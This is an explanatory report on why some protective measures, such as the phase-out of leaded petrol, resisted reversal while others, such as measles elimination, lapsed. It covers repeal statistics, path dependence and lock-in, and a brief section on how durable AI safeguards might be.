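# Why some protective measures became hard to reverse, and whether AI safeguards can be made to last the same way

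## What it means for a protection to last

Governments spent decades getting rid of measles and leaded petrol for road cars. Measles has returned in several countries that had eliminated it, but leaded petrol is not known to have returned in any country that gave it up. Keeping lead out of petrol now takes very little work, while keeping measles out requires vaccinating each new generation of children.

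In August 2021, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) announced that Algeria had become the last country to phase out leaded petrol for road cars. Drivers had used the fuel since 1923, and its toxic exhaust causes heart disease, strokes and developmental delays in children. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) gives the UN's estimate that ending its use prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel. Ryan (2026), in *Canadian City Asks Ottawa for 100LL Phaseout Timeline*, reports that the city of Pitt Meadows wants to know whether Canada will follow the United States toward a 2030 target for unleaded aviation fuel.

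A country has eliminated measles when the virus no longer spreads continuously within it, and it loses that status when the same strain circulates there for twelve months or more. The United States reached elimination in 2000 and lost it on 17 November 2026, the same day as Mexico and Bolivia, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). Canada had lost it a year earlier, which led the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025) to withdraw the whole region's status. The vaccine was still on the market in the United States, but ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026) reports that the share of kindergarteners who had received it fell from 95% in the 2019–2020 school year to 92% in 2025–2026. Health officials regard 95% as the level that keeps outbreaks down. The country had fewer than 300 cases in 2024 and 5,412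 in 2026 by mid-November. A country can regain the status, and Canada has already stopped the outbreak that caused it to lose its own, according to 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026).

Russia's fuel shortage in 2026 was a hard test of the petrol result. Ukraine had been attacking Russian refineries for months, and as fuel ran short the government loosened its fuel standards step by step. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Russia authorizes refineries to lower gasoline environmental requirements* (2026) relays a newspaper report that some refineries got permission in autumn 2025 to sell petrol and diesel outside the normal limits until 1 May 2026, and that the government later extended the permission. BlackSeaNews' *Правительство РФ разрешило производить и ввозить в страну запрещенный более 10 лет* reports that by August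 the government had legalised "Euro-2" petrol, which Russia banned in 2013, until July 2027. Euro-2 petrol may contain 500 milligrams of sulphur per kilogram, against 10 under the ordinary Russian standard. It has no limit on benzene, and it may contain a toxic additive that raises octane, the fuel's resistance to knocking in the engine. The reported changes do not include lead, which also raises octane. This is weak evidence that lead is harder to bring back than sulphur, because it comes from a press summary of a decree, but few governments have had a stronger reason to bring lead back.

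### What makes going back expensive

A protection is a device, rule or service that someone adopts to reduce a harm to people who may not be paying for it. For example, a motorbike rider buys a silencer, which reduces the noise for neighbours. Protections remain vulnerable because the person who pays is often not the person who benefits, and someone can usually save money or trouble by dropping them.

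Whether a protection lasts depends partly on the capital stock, economists' term for the long-lived equipment and structures in use at a given time, such as all the refrigerators in a town's kitchens. A new rule about refrigerators quickly changes what shops sell, but it changes what is in those kitchens only as people replace their old refrigerators. This slowness also helps an established protection last, because a repeal does not change the refrigerators people already own.

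Path dependence means that earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder. In a kitchen with a gas pipe, for example, the next gas cooker needs only a connection, while the first electric one may need new wiring, so the household tends to stay with gas even if it would choose electricity when starting from scratch. Path dependence favours whichever option came first, whether or not it is safer.

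Sunk investment is money that people have already spent on complying with a rule and cannot recover if the rule is repealed. Suppose a city requires landlords to install safer wiring, at $2,000 a flat, and to pay $20 a year for an inspection. Repeal would save a landlord both expenses before the work is done, but only the $20 a year afterward. A landlord who has paid may even prefer to keep the rule, because repeal would let rivals offer flats without the same expense. Political scientists use the term policy feedback for effects like this, in which a rule changes who has a reason to defend it. A costly rule is therefore often most at risk before its deadline, when people have not yet spent the money to comply.

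Lock-in is a state in which going back costs the people able to do it more than they would gain. If tearing out the safe wiring and putting back the old kind costs $500, a landlord who saves $20 a year needs 25 years to break even, and the wiring is locked in for anyone with a shorter horizon. In general, going back does not pay when

cost of switching back > yearly saving × number of years the saving lasts.

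That inequality does not include the tenants' safety. Lock-in depends on the costs and gains of whoever can undo the protection, so a protection can save many lives without being locked in. The inequality can also flip when circumstances change. In Russia, a fuel shortage raised the gain from selling dirty petrol, and the government relaxed the standard by decree. Anastasia Bunina, a fuel-market analyst cited by BlackSeaNews, notes that modern engines are not built for such fuel and that its sulphur damages valves, injectors and catalytic converters. But much of that cost falls on drivers, who did not issue the decree.

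### Four ways a protection comes undone

The simplest kind of reversal is a government repealing or delaying a rule. The Russian petrol decree is a temporary repeal. A delay counts as a reversal because equipment that people buy in the meantime may stay in use for years. A regulator can also withdraw a requirement without a vote in the legislature, by interpreting the existing law differently. In October 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) ended federal requirements for fuel additives such as engine cleaners by declaring that these products are not "flammable liquid fuels". It estimated that this would save businesses up to $10.7 billion over 30 years and said that existing consumer protections remain.

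Enforcement can stop while the rule remains in place. A town that lays off its traffic wardens still has parking restrictions, and drivers may obey them for some weeks. This form of reversal is hard to see from outside, because anyone who checks the law will find it unchanged. It can be the quickest to repair if the town has kept the signs and the records.

Users can remove or bypass a protective device. A cook who takes the battery out of a smoke alarm because toast sets it off has reversed a protection in ten seconds, without any change in law or policing. This is usually called tampering when the equipment's owner, or someone working for the owner, does it. How often it happens depends on how much the device annoys its users or costs them, and on how much skill it takes to remove.

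Upkeep can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. Every year there are new children with no immunity to measles, and a country that vaccinates slightly fewer of them each time loses its protection. PBS News' *U.S. and Mexico officially lose measles-elimination status* (2026) reports that the virus has spread largely among the unvaccinated. Inquisitr's *PAHO strips US, Mexico and Bolivia of measles elimination status* (2026) quotes Jarbas Barbosa, the director of the Pan American Health Organization, as saying that elimination "is not a trophy that is won once and placed on a shelf". Politics also plays a part. The US government still recommends the measles vaccine, but medical organisations have criticised the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., for past statements about vaccines and for cutting the number of recommended childhood vaccines.

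A protection can be safe from one of these and vulnerable to another. A law requiring smoke alarms in rented flats is unlikely to be repealed, because no political party wants more fires, but people still take the batteries out when cooking sets the alarms off. A manufacturer can prevent this by sealing in a battery that lasts ten years, but then someone has to remember to replace the whole unit when the battery runs out. This replaces a tampering problem with an upkeep problem, which may be a good trade, but a designer should know they are making it. Asking whether a protection will last therefore means little without specifying who might undo it and how.

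### Four protections with different weak points

Catalytic converters turn toxic gases in a car's exhaust into less harmful ones. Lead ruins them, so cars that had them needed unleaded fuel. Although the converter and the fuel came to depend on each other, a car's owner can still cut the converter off with a saw.

Refrigerants are the fluids that carry heat out of refrigerators and air conditioners. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out the ones that destroy the ozone layer, which gave chemical companies that could sell substitutes a reason to want the treaty to work.

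Building codes set minimum standards for construction, such as how well a frame must withstand an earthquake. A building that meets the code keeps its strength even if the code is later weakened or repealed. But the protection spreads slowly, because codes mostly exempt existing buildings, a practice called grandfathering.

Once people are vaccinated, no later government can take away their immunity. But each new child also has to be vaccinated, so continued protection depends every year on clinics, budgets and parents' trust.

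### What a safeguard on AI is

An AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, code or actions by passing its input through a very large set of numbers, called weights. The developer starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly, in a process called training, until the model's output fits an enormous body of examples. The trained weights are stored in a file, which can be hundreds of gigabytes for a large model, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

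Many developers keep that file on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model over the internet. Others publish it, making the model open-weight, which means anyone may download its weights. Users can also change an open-weight model, for example by fine-tuning it, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour for a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write notes in its house style. Training and running a large model require AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications at the same time. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres.

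An AI safeguard is a measure that keeps an AI system from causing harm, or people from using it to cause harm. A developer may train a model to refuse requests for help with building a weapon, or run a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model. Engineers have proposed building functions into AI chips that would verify or limit how buyers use the chips. Legislators can require developers to test models before release, and a company can promise to run such tests voluntarily.

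These measures can be bypassed or removed in different ways. A customer who uses a model over the internet cannot delete the developer's filter but may find a wording that gets past it. The developer can delete the filter in an afternoon, and may want to if it is slow or drives customers away. If an open-weight model's refusals exist only in its weights, anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, and the developer cannot restore them in that person's copy.

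Durability is a pressing question for AI because a released capability cannot be recalled, while a safeguard can be removed. When a carmaker finds a fault, it can write to the registered owners, and even the cars whose owners ignore the letter will eventually be scrapped. The switch to unleaded petrol got easier over time because old cars were replaced each year by cars built for the new fuel. When a model's weights have been copied to a thousand hard drives, there is no register of who holds them, and the copies do not wear out as cars do.

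The worry is strongest for weights that have been published or stolen, because a developer that still controls the weights can withdraw a model in a day. Even then, the need for chips limits the damage, since the weights are useless without hardware to run them, and chips are expensive and wear out. That limit is weaker for a model small enough to run on a home computer. An old model may also matter less as the world adapts to it. For example, its ability to find software flaws is of little use once programmers have fixed the flaws it can find. Advice on making a poison does not become outdated in that way. How much the asymmetry matters therefore depends on the capability and how much hardware it needs.

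Durability is not a merit in itself. Builders once put asbestos into walls and ceilings to protect against fire. It worked and it lasted, but its fibres cause cancer. Removing it is slow and costly, and much of it is still there. Leaded petrol also lasted nearly a century, with engines and refineries built around it. AI safeguards could go wrong in similar ways. A chip function that can stop a terrorist from training a model could also let a government cut off its critics. A testing rule written around one year's models may miss the dangerous ones five years later, while small firms still pay for the tests. There is even a case for the Russian decree, which the energy ministry called a temporary measure to prevent shortages. A sulphur limit that no minister could suspend might have left more drivers without fuel. Someone designing a protection to last has to decide at the outset who should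 still be able to change it and how hard that should be.

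## Estimating how likely a protection is to be reversed

How hard a protection should be to change depends partly on how often protections are reversed when their designers take no special care to prevent it. Nobody seems to have counted this for protections in general. Researchers have counted it for laws, spending programmes and ballot measures, nearly all of them American. Those counts give a starting estimate for repeal, the easiest of the four kinds of reversal to observe.

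### How often laws and programmes disappear

A count of old laws still in force is, on its own, weak evidence that passing a law has lasting effects, because voters might have passed the same laws by now anyway. To address this, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 state policies that American voters have decided since 1900 by votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Whether a measure gets 49% or 51% is close to luck, so measures that barely passed should resemble measures that barely failed in everything except the result. Any later difference between the groups is then an effect of passing. Economists call this design a regression discontinuity.

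In Freitas-Groff's study, just under 80% of the measures that barely passed were in operation a century after the vote, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. The gap narrowed mostly in the first few decades, as supporters of defeated measures tried again and won. The results looked similar across subjects and political leanings. But the study had few observations on any one subject, including pollution rules, and it counted a policy as surviving if some version of it was in operation.

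Spending programmes do not last as long. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked US federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised their finding that a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of new programmes end or turn into something else within a decade. Patashnik added that people think programmes are immortal because they look only at the ones that survived.

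Political scientist Jordan Ragusa used the strictest test. He took a standard list of landmark American laws from 1951 to 2006 and recorded when, if ever, Congress formally repealed at least one provision of each, according to LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010). The risk of such a repeal rises for about ten years after a law passes and then falls. Good Authority, a political science site, puts it at about 13% per two-year Congress at the peak and perhaps 3% after forty years. If the rate fell in a straight line between those points, about three-quarters of the laws still intact at year ten would lose a provision by year forty. A steeper early fall would make the share smaller.

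So one study finds most policies still in place after a century, and another implies that most major laws lose a provision within a few decades. Both can be right, because a law with a thousand provisions can lose one and stay in force. In 2010, Ragusa estimated that the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's new health care law, had a 52% to 69% chance of losing a provision, depending on election results, and the law's size accounted for much of that estimate. For someone designing a protection, the relevant risk is losing the provision that does the protecting.

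The studies agree more about timing. Reversal is most likely in the first decade, and the risk also depends on who holds power. Ragusa and Nate Birkhead studied major repeals from 1877 to 2012 and found that they came in spikes. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) links these spikes to ideologically united majorities that have just regained power after a long time in the minority. Such a majority won Congress in 1994 and soon repealed the National Maximum Speed Law, which had limited speeds on American roads. Reversing the law required little more than new signs, since drivers could keep the same cars.

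In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa found that over 60 years, bills to repeal laws were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills. Ragusa explains that lawmakers writing a new law can adjust it and trade favours until enough of them agree, whereas a simple repeal can only restore the old policy. Ragusa also found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly. If that is right, working well does less to save a protection from repeal than its designers might hope.

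### Why a surviving law overstates the protection

Counting the laws that survive can miss important changes to them. The Affordable Care Act is still law, but Scheffler (2024) describes its "ghosts", important provisions that Congress or the courts repealed or scaled back, some before they took effect. The law required most people to have health insurance, and in one of the best-known changes, Congress reduced the penalty for not having it to $0 while leaving the text largely alone. Ragusa lists other ways to undo a law without repealing it, including cutting its funding and letting it expire.

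A law can weaken without being changed, because the world changes around it. Political scientists call this drift. Inflation shrinks a benefit fixed in dollars, for example, and a fine that hurt in 1980 may be a minor business expense now. The American acid rain programme had a related problem. It set a falling limit on pollution from power plants, let companies trade permits, and met its target. But Carlson and Burtraw (2019), in the introduction to *Lessons from the Clean Air Act*, report that it "essentially collapsed" after its second phase because it did not adapt to new science, costs and technology.

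Carlson and Burtraw, borrowing from Patashnik, call a policy durable if it still achieves its purpose once the coalition that passed it has gone. That is a better test for a protection than whether its text survives, but it is harder to apply because someone has to measure whether the purpose is being achieved. A rough estimate can start by multiplying the chances that each part of the protection holds. Suppose a rule requiring a safety device has a 90% chance of standing in ten years, inspectors have an 80% chance of still enforcing it if it stands, and 85% of owners keep the device connected when they do. The expected share of units with a working device under an enforced rule is then 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85, or about 61%, compared with the 90% chance that the rule stands.

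The multiplication can also give too low a result, because some protections outlast their rules. If a city repeals its wiring rule, the safe wiring already installed still protects tenants, but the multiplication leaves those flats out.

### Why going back gets more expensive

In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a small early lead can become permanent. In his model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two products. Each product becomes more useful as more people own it, perhaps because repair shops stock its parts. Economists call this increasing returns.

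Take two table saws, one plain and one with a brake that stops the blade when it touches skin. Half the buyers would pay $40 more for the plain saw, the other half would pay $40 more for the braked one, and every 1,000 owners of a type add $1 to its value. A buyer who likes the plain saw will choose the braked one anyway when

value added per owner × lead of braked saws over plain saws > $40.

At $0.001 per owner, both groups buy the braked saw once it leads by more than 40,000 owners, and from then on its lead only grows. The plain saw can win in the same way if more of the buyers who prefer it happen to arrive early.

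In the model, when a safer product has increasing returns, a rule or subsidy may need to last only until the product passes the threshold. A product that gains nothing from having other owners never reaches the threshold, so the rule has to stay permanently.

Arthur's model leaves out the cost of replacing what people already own. The economist Paul David, writing at about the same time, included it. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, lists David's three conditions: the parts of a system must fit together, a common technique must get cheaper or better as more people use it, and the investment must be hard to reverse. Railways meet all three. Builders of new lines have nearly always copied the gauge (the distance between the rails) of the lines they join, even when engineers preferred another, and railway companies are reluctant to change gauge unless their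 neighbours do too.

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applied the idea to government. According to Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008), Pierson holds that politics is especially likely to reinforce existing arrangements. Political effort works only if many others join in, so people stay with existing groups and parties. Laws and agencies are everywhere, and people arrange their affairs around them. Those in office can use their authority to strengthen their own side. Politics is also complicated enough that voters may not notice when an arrangement fails.

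A rule can also create groups that defend it. E. E. Schattschneider observed this in American tariffs in 1935. Industries that depended on a tariff became its "fighting legions", while the firms it hurt adapted or closed, and he concluded that "new policies create a new politics". Coate and Morris formalized a similar idea in *Policy Persistence* (1995). A company that gets a subsidy for locating in a poor region builds a factory there, and then values the subsidy more than it did before. Coate and Morris show that such a policy can persist even when an alternative would have left some people better off and nobody worse off.

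Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) compares reforms that lasted with reforms that did not. When the United States stopped setting air fares and routes in 1978, airlines rebuilt their networks and new carriers entered, so the industry that had wanted the old system no longer existed in the same form. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special exemptions but gave few organised groups a reason to oppose new ones, and Congress later added some. The difference seems to have been how much people rearranged their businesses after the law passed.

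Regulations that protect the public start at a disadvantage compared with benefit programmes. People who receive a pension know it and will fight to keep it, whereas a pollution rule puts heavy costs on a few companies and spreads small benefits over millions of people, most of whom never think about them. *The Quest for Durability*, the opening chapter of Jordan and Moore's *Durable by Design?* (2020), therefore predicts that such rules will provoke more opposition than benefit programmes do, an effect it calls negative feedback. One remedy it considers is requiring companies to make large investments early, so that they have something to lose if the rule is reversed. The chapter also criticises earlier research for starting from policies that had lasted and tracing them backwards, which leaves out the policies that failed.

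A protection can be reversed even when it has defenders. In early 2025 Ragusa thought the clean-energy subsidies in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act had a good chance of surviving, partly because 18 House Republicans had asked their leaders not to repeal its tax credits "prematurely". Congress ended or shortened many of those credits that July. Freitas-Groff's evidence also fits the theory poorly, because it gives no sign that policies build their own support over time or that voters come to like them. The best explanation is that people stop paying attention. A referendum puts an issue in the news briefly, and afterwards few politicians have a reason to bring it up again. Policies likely to attract more interest after the vote were less likely to last.

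These findings conflict less than they seem to. Freitas-Groff looked at a wide mix of state policies, many of which may never have required anyone to build a factory or refit a building. Feedback from investment should matter most where compliance is expensive and specialised, but that is a guess, and the referendum data cannot settle it.

### Locked in, or still wanted?

A simpler explanation for why some things last is that they were good choices. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) make this argument against Arthur and David in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*. Countries that drive on the left do so because of their history, but driving on the right would serve them no better. In other cases people regret an outcome, but nobody could have known better when they chose. Liebowitz and Margolis see a serious problem only where people ended up with a worse option even though a better one was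 known and worth switching to. They doubt that this happens often, because if a better product were worth the cost of switching, its seller could profit by lending it out, guaranteeing it or paying people to switch.

Their objection matters to anyone copying a durable protection. If unsafe wiring hasn't returned because tearing out the safe kind is too expensive, a designer can try to make other protections expensive to remove. But if it hasn't returned because everyone now prefers safe wiring, the designer has learned only that popular protections last. The two cases look the same in years when nobody is pushing to reverse the protection.

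The two explanations predict different behaviour among people who have nothing invested. If a city repeals its wiring rule, landlords with safe wiring will keep it under either explanation, so their behaviour doesn't help to tell the two apart. Builders of new flats have no old wiring to tear out. If they go on installing the safe kind, either people want it or suppliers no longer stock anything else, which is the effect in Arthur's model. If they return to the cheap kind, only the cost of conversion was protecting the older flats. Seeing which kind people choose when both are sold at the same price would help to separate demand from limited supply.

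Another test is whether a protection survives a moderate rise in the gain from dropping it, as a locked-in protection should. Russia's fuel shortage caused such a rise, and the reported decrees loosened limits on sulphur without mentioning lead. But this does not show that the protection against lead was locked in, because Russian officials may simply have thought lead too dangerous and still wanted the protection.

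The referendum study comes closest to a clean comparison, because voters wanted much the same things on the day of the vote whether their measure passed or failed. A century later, about 40% of the defeated measures had been adopted anyway, which is roughly the share that later voters or legislators would have wanted without the early win. About 80% of the measures that passed were still in place, so roughly half of those survivors are there because of the early win. That is more than Liebowitz and Margolis's argument would suggest. Their argument is stronger for markets, where someone can make money by correcting a mistake, than for legislatures, where often nobody can.

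Yet the referendum result is not lock-in as this report uses the term either. If policies survive because nobody is paying attention, they might be easy to repeal for the people able to do it. Such a protection can last for decades and then be repealed quickly once a company or a minister has a good reason to look at it. Designers should be wary of treating a long quiet period as proof that a protection is strong.

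### Six questions to ask of any protection

Someone estimating how likely a protection is to be reversed can start with the repeal rates above and then adjust for the case at hand. The answer to each question indicates whether to raise or lower the estimate, but the size of the adjustment is a matter of judgement because none of the studies measures it.

1. Does the equipment work worse without it? Modern refrigerators close with a magnetic strip, which lets a trapped child push the door open. The strip also keeps the cold in, so an owner who removed it would spoil the food. A lawnmower that stops when its user releases the handle cuts grass just as well with the handle tied down, and some owners tie it down.

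2. Who pays for it in daily use? A small annoyance that recurs every day can do more damage than a large bill paid once. The risk is greatest when the annoyance falls on the person who can reach the device, as it does with the lawnmower. If the cost falls on someone who cannot remove the protection, that person has to persuade somebody else to do it.

3. Who loses money if it is undone? A company has a reason to fight when repeal would destroy the market for something it sells or, as with the landlords who had paid for safer wiring, let rivals undercut it. In 1982, some American refiners that had already paid to remove lead from petrol opposed looser limits for their competitors. A few large losers usually defend a rule better than many small ones, since they can organise more easily. The same count should include whoever would gain from repeal.

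4. How long does the stock last? Carlson and Burtraw put a typical car's life at 15 years and note that heavy trucks may run for thirty, while some American power plants are more than seventy years old. Equipment that lasts this long slows a protection's arrival as well as its loss, so the protection passes through its most dangerous political decade with few units in place.

5. Who must keep acting? A useful exercise is to list everyone who has to do something next year for the protection to work, such as an inspector, a budget committee or a parent. Public inattention helps a law that stays in force by default. It harms a protection that someone has to renew, because the same forgetfulness that stops a repeal also stops the renewal. An expiry date in a law has this effect too, since opponents then need only wait.

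6. Does removal show? Anyone can see that a staircase has lost its handrail. A smoke alarm with no battery looks the same from the floor as one that works, unless its maker adds a light or a warning sound. When removal is visible, neighbours can complain and inspectors know where to go. For a law, the equivalent is a regular public report on what it achieves, which *The Quest for Durability* lists among the ways to keep a policy's supporters interested. Publicity has a cost as well, because it also reminds opponents that the rule exists.

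## Building a protection into equipment: catalytic converters and unleaded fuel

A car runs about as well with a broken catalytic converter as with a working one, and its owner breathes only a tiny share of the pollution the converter prevents. Owners therefore have little personal reason to keep it working, and in the 1980s many American drivers ruined or disabled their cars' emission controls. The switch to unleaded petrol, introduced to protect converters, was much harder to reverse. In 1981 the US government set out to loosen its limits on lead in petrol but ended up tightening them.

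### How the converter changed the fuel

American refiners used lead because it was a cheap way to raise octane, which let carmakers build more powerful engines. The Clean Air Act of 1970 started lead's decline, though it was aimed at other pollutants. In it, Congress ordered carmakers to cut the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) in new cars' exhaust by 90% by the 1975 model year, and to make a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. No existing technology could do this. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, calls the approach technology-forcing, meaning that Congress set the limit and left carmakers to invent or license a device that met it.

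Congress and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the Act, postponed the deadlines several times, and the full cut in hydrocarbons did not apply until the 1980 model year. But the interim limits were strict enough that carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to their 1975 models.

A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust pipe that holds a honeycomb coated with platinum or similar metals. When hot exhaust passes over the coating, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons turn into carbon dioxide and water. Lead in the exhaust settles on the metal and stops the gases from reaching it. Carmakers could not sell working converters unless drivers could buy unleaded petrol, and filling stations had little reason to stock it until there were cars that needed it.

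*The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) describes how the EPA broke this deadlock in 1974. The agency required filling stations to offer unleaded petrol, and required cars that needed it to have a filler inlet too narrow for the nozzle of a leaded pump. Owners of older cars could still buy leaded petrol, so its sales fell roughly in step with the number of old cars on the road.

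The EPA also limited how much lead refineries could use, but it delayed the limits from 1975 until October 1979. Large refineries then had to average no more than 0.8 grams of lead per gallon for a year, and 0.5 grams after that. Small ones got looser limits, up to 2.65 grams. The average covered leaded and unleaded petrol together, so a refinery could comply by selling more unleaded while keeping, or even raising, the amount of lead in its leaded grade.

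By the early 1980s the lead in American petrol had fallen by about 80%. Newell and Rogers report that the limits and people replacing their cars had together cut lead by as much in 1981 as replacing cars alone would have by about 1987. They credit the limits with about 36% of the reduction between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons of lead. Most of the rest came from people buying new cars, which they would have done anyway.

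The converter also led engineers to add sensors and a small computer to the car, because it cleans exhaust best when the engine burns fuel and air in almost exactly the right proportions. Johnson argues that carmakers began this work grudgingly, but that by the 1980s engineers were pursuing it because the problem interested them. They ended up with computers controlling the whole engine. By then, a carmaker that wanted to go back to the cars of 1970 would have had to give up computerized engine control as well as the converter.

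### The attempt to relax the limits

President Reagan took office in January 1981 promising to cut regulation. That August the White House announced a review of the lead limits. According to Loeb's *Leading the Charge*, all sides expected the review to weaken the limits. Many refiners had opposed lead regulation since the 1920s and now had a sympathetic government.

Two groups were pressing the EPA for relief. Small refineries, about 60% of the total, were struggling to meet the deadlines because most lacked the equipment to make high-octane petrol without lead. They had also just lost the federal controls on oil prices and supplies that had favoured them during the 1970s. The number of American refineries had grown from 268 in 1973 to 324 in 1981, when the government lifted the last of those controls, and within two years it was back to its 1973 level.

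The other group, the companies that made lead additives, argued that the limits were unnecessary because lead was on its way out anyway. People who want to repeal a protection that is working can often make a similar argument, and here it was half true. Cars with converters would still have needed unleaded petrol whatever the outcome of the review, so the long decline in lead would have continued. But looser limits would have let refiners put more lead into the fuel used by older cars, a great many of which were still on the road.

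The EPA considered deferring the deadlines and relaxing the limits. Some of its staff objected strongly, as did environmental groups and public health officials, and in 1982 the Centers for Disease Control released new evidence of the harm lead was doing. Nearly all refiners backed repeal at first, but several of the larger companies then realized that they were already paying for equipment to replace lead and that looser limits would help competitors that were not. These larger companies wanted the government to keep the limits and end the exemptions for small refineries.

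In October 1982 the EPA narrowed the definition of a small refinery and set special treatment for small refineries to end by the middle of 1983. It also set a limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon that applied to leaded petrol alone, so refiners could no longer comply by selling more unleaded. Small refineries challenged the new rules and won only slightly longer deadlines.

### Letting refineries trade lead credits

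The same rules let a refinery that used less lead than it was allowed sell the difference, so the limit became an average across all participating refineries. For example, two refineries that each made a million gallons of leaded petrol in a quarter could together use 2.2 million grams of lead. If a modern refinery used 0.7 grams a gallon, an older one could use 1.5 grams by buying 400,000 grams of credit. At a cent a gram, around the top of the range for early trades, the credit would cost $4,000, far less than new equipment.

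Trading solved a political problem for the administration. It gave small refineries flexibility while preserving the limits for large ones, and officials who had promised relief could point to a market-based rule. Loeb notes that people had promoted emissions trading as a way to loosen regulation, but that here it made a stricter rule acceptable. The credits refineries traded rose from about 7% of all lead in use in the third quarter of 1983 to more than half in the second quarter of 1987.

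Credits had value only while the limit was binding, so trading also gave sellers a reason to want a strict limit. Kerr and Newell (2001), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, studied refineries from 1971 to 1995 and found that trading made investment in replacement technology more efficient. Refineries that could replace lead cheaply, and so could expect to sell credits, became more likely to invest relative to those that would be buying them. A rule needs the support of companies like these. But a refinery where replacing lead was expensive could buy credits instead of investing and stay as dependent on lead as before, until the credits ran out.

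Trading also made the rule harder to police. Some large filling stations found that mixing alcohol into leaded petrol lowered its lead per gallon and earned them credits. The EPA had expected reports from about 250 refineries, but about 300 of these blenders were reporting trades by the start of 1985, and twice as many a year later. While EPA staff processed their error-filled reports by hand, sellers could pass on invalid credits, and some could disappear before anyone caught them.

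In March 1985 the agency announced that the limit on lead in gasoline would fall from 1.1 grams to 0.5 that July and to 0.1 at the start of 1986 (EPA, 1985). Refineries that cut early could bank credits for use through 1987, and they banked 10.6 billion grams, more than the agency had forecast. The EPA stopped at 0.1 grams because it believed some older engines needed a little lead to protect their valves. A full ban on lead in road fuel took effect in 1996, after refiners had already removed almost all of it.

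### Why refiners changed sides

According to Loeb, refiners turned against relaxing the lead limits because the public firmly opposed it and because refiners that had already invested cared more about equal treatment than about deregulation. Newell and Rogers also stress the new health evidence. All three factors worked against relaxation in 1982, so the outcome alone doesn't show which mattered most.

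Large and small refiners faced the same public and the same medical findings, but large companies with investments under way came to defend the limits, while small refineries still opposed them in 1985. Investment explains that difference better than health evidence does. Public opinion might also explain some of it, if large companies that sold petrol under their own names had more to lose from public anger.

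Sunk investment was not enough by itself, though. Large refiners had already started spending while the industry was still united behind repeal. Like the landlords who had paid for safer wiring, they came to defend the rule because they had rivals who had not paid. The exemption for small refineries had therefore preserved a group that wanted repeal, but it had also annoyed the companies best placed to stop it.

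Investment explains the cut to 0.1 grams less well, because that cut also required new spending from large refiners. The health evidence probably mattered most for this cut. The EPA estimated that the 1986 limit would cost refiners $608 million in its first year. It expected the limit to save about $900 million in maintenance, since lead salts corrode exhaust systems and spark plugs, and about $600 million in medical and remedial-education costs for children. It also estimated benefits of over $5 billion a year from lower blood pressure in adults, though this figure was more uncertain. The White House budget office supported the rule. By then most refiners accepted the case for removing lead, and only the additive makers and small refineries still opposed the rule.

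The earlier investment also helped with this. The EPA's analysts concluded that a very tight limit was feasible partly because large refiners already had the technology to go below the old one. So the most plausible account is that investment broke up the coalition for repeal in 1982, and that medical evidence then persuaded the government to adopt the very tight limit while it was cheap to do so. This remains a judgement, because there is no second country with only one of these causes to compare.

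### How drivers got round the narrow inlet

While refiners argued in Washington, drivers were undoing the protection by putting leaded petrol in cars built for unleaded, a practice called misfuelling. In the mid-1980s leaded petrol sold for about 7 cents a gallon less than unleaded, so a driver who used 500 gallons a year could save $35. Misfuelling took only a funnel or a few minutes spent widening the fuel inlet. The EPA thought the difference in production cost was under 2 cents a gallon and the rest of the price gap was mainly marketing, so the companies' pricing created much of the temptation.

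In EPA tests on ordinary cars, a single tankful of leaded petrol damaged the converter enough to triple hydrocarbon emissions on average and double carbon monoxide. A lightly poisoned converter recovered some of its function once the car went back to unleaded. Continued use of leaded petrol damaged the converter permanently, and cars built to the 1980 standards ended up emitting more than the 1975 standards allowed. Owners could not have noticed the damage from how the car drove.

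The agency also inspected 4,426 cars and light trucks from the 1975 to 1984 model years in 14 cities. The Los Angeles Times' *Smog Control Abuse Cited* reports that 22% showed obvious tampering with some part of the emission controls. Another 29% were classed as "arguably tampered", meaning inspectors could not tell whether the damage was deliberate, and 4% were malfunctioning. Fewer than half therefore had clearly intact controls, though the vehicles were at most about ten years old. Fourteen per cent had been running on leaded petrol.

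These drivers helped bring about the 1985 cut in lead. In 1982 the EPA had predicted that refiners would use 21.4 billion grams of lead in 1988. By 1985 its forecast for 1988 was 35.7 billion, 67% higher, and it blamed the increase on the 16% of drivers who, by its count, were putting leaded petrol into cars that required unleaded. The EPA could enforce a 90% cut in the lead in leaded petrol by supervising a few hundred refineries and blenders, instead of watching millions of drivers at the pump. The cut also made each misfuelled tank far less harmful, and misfuelling became impossible once refiners stopped making leaded petrol.

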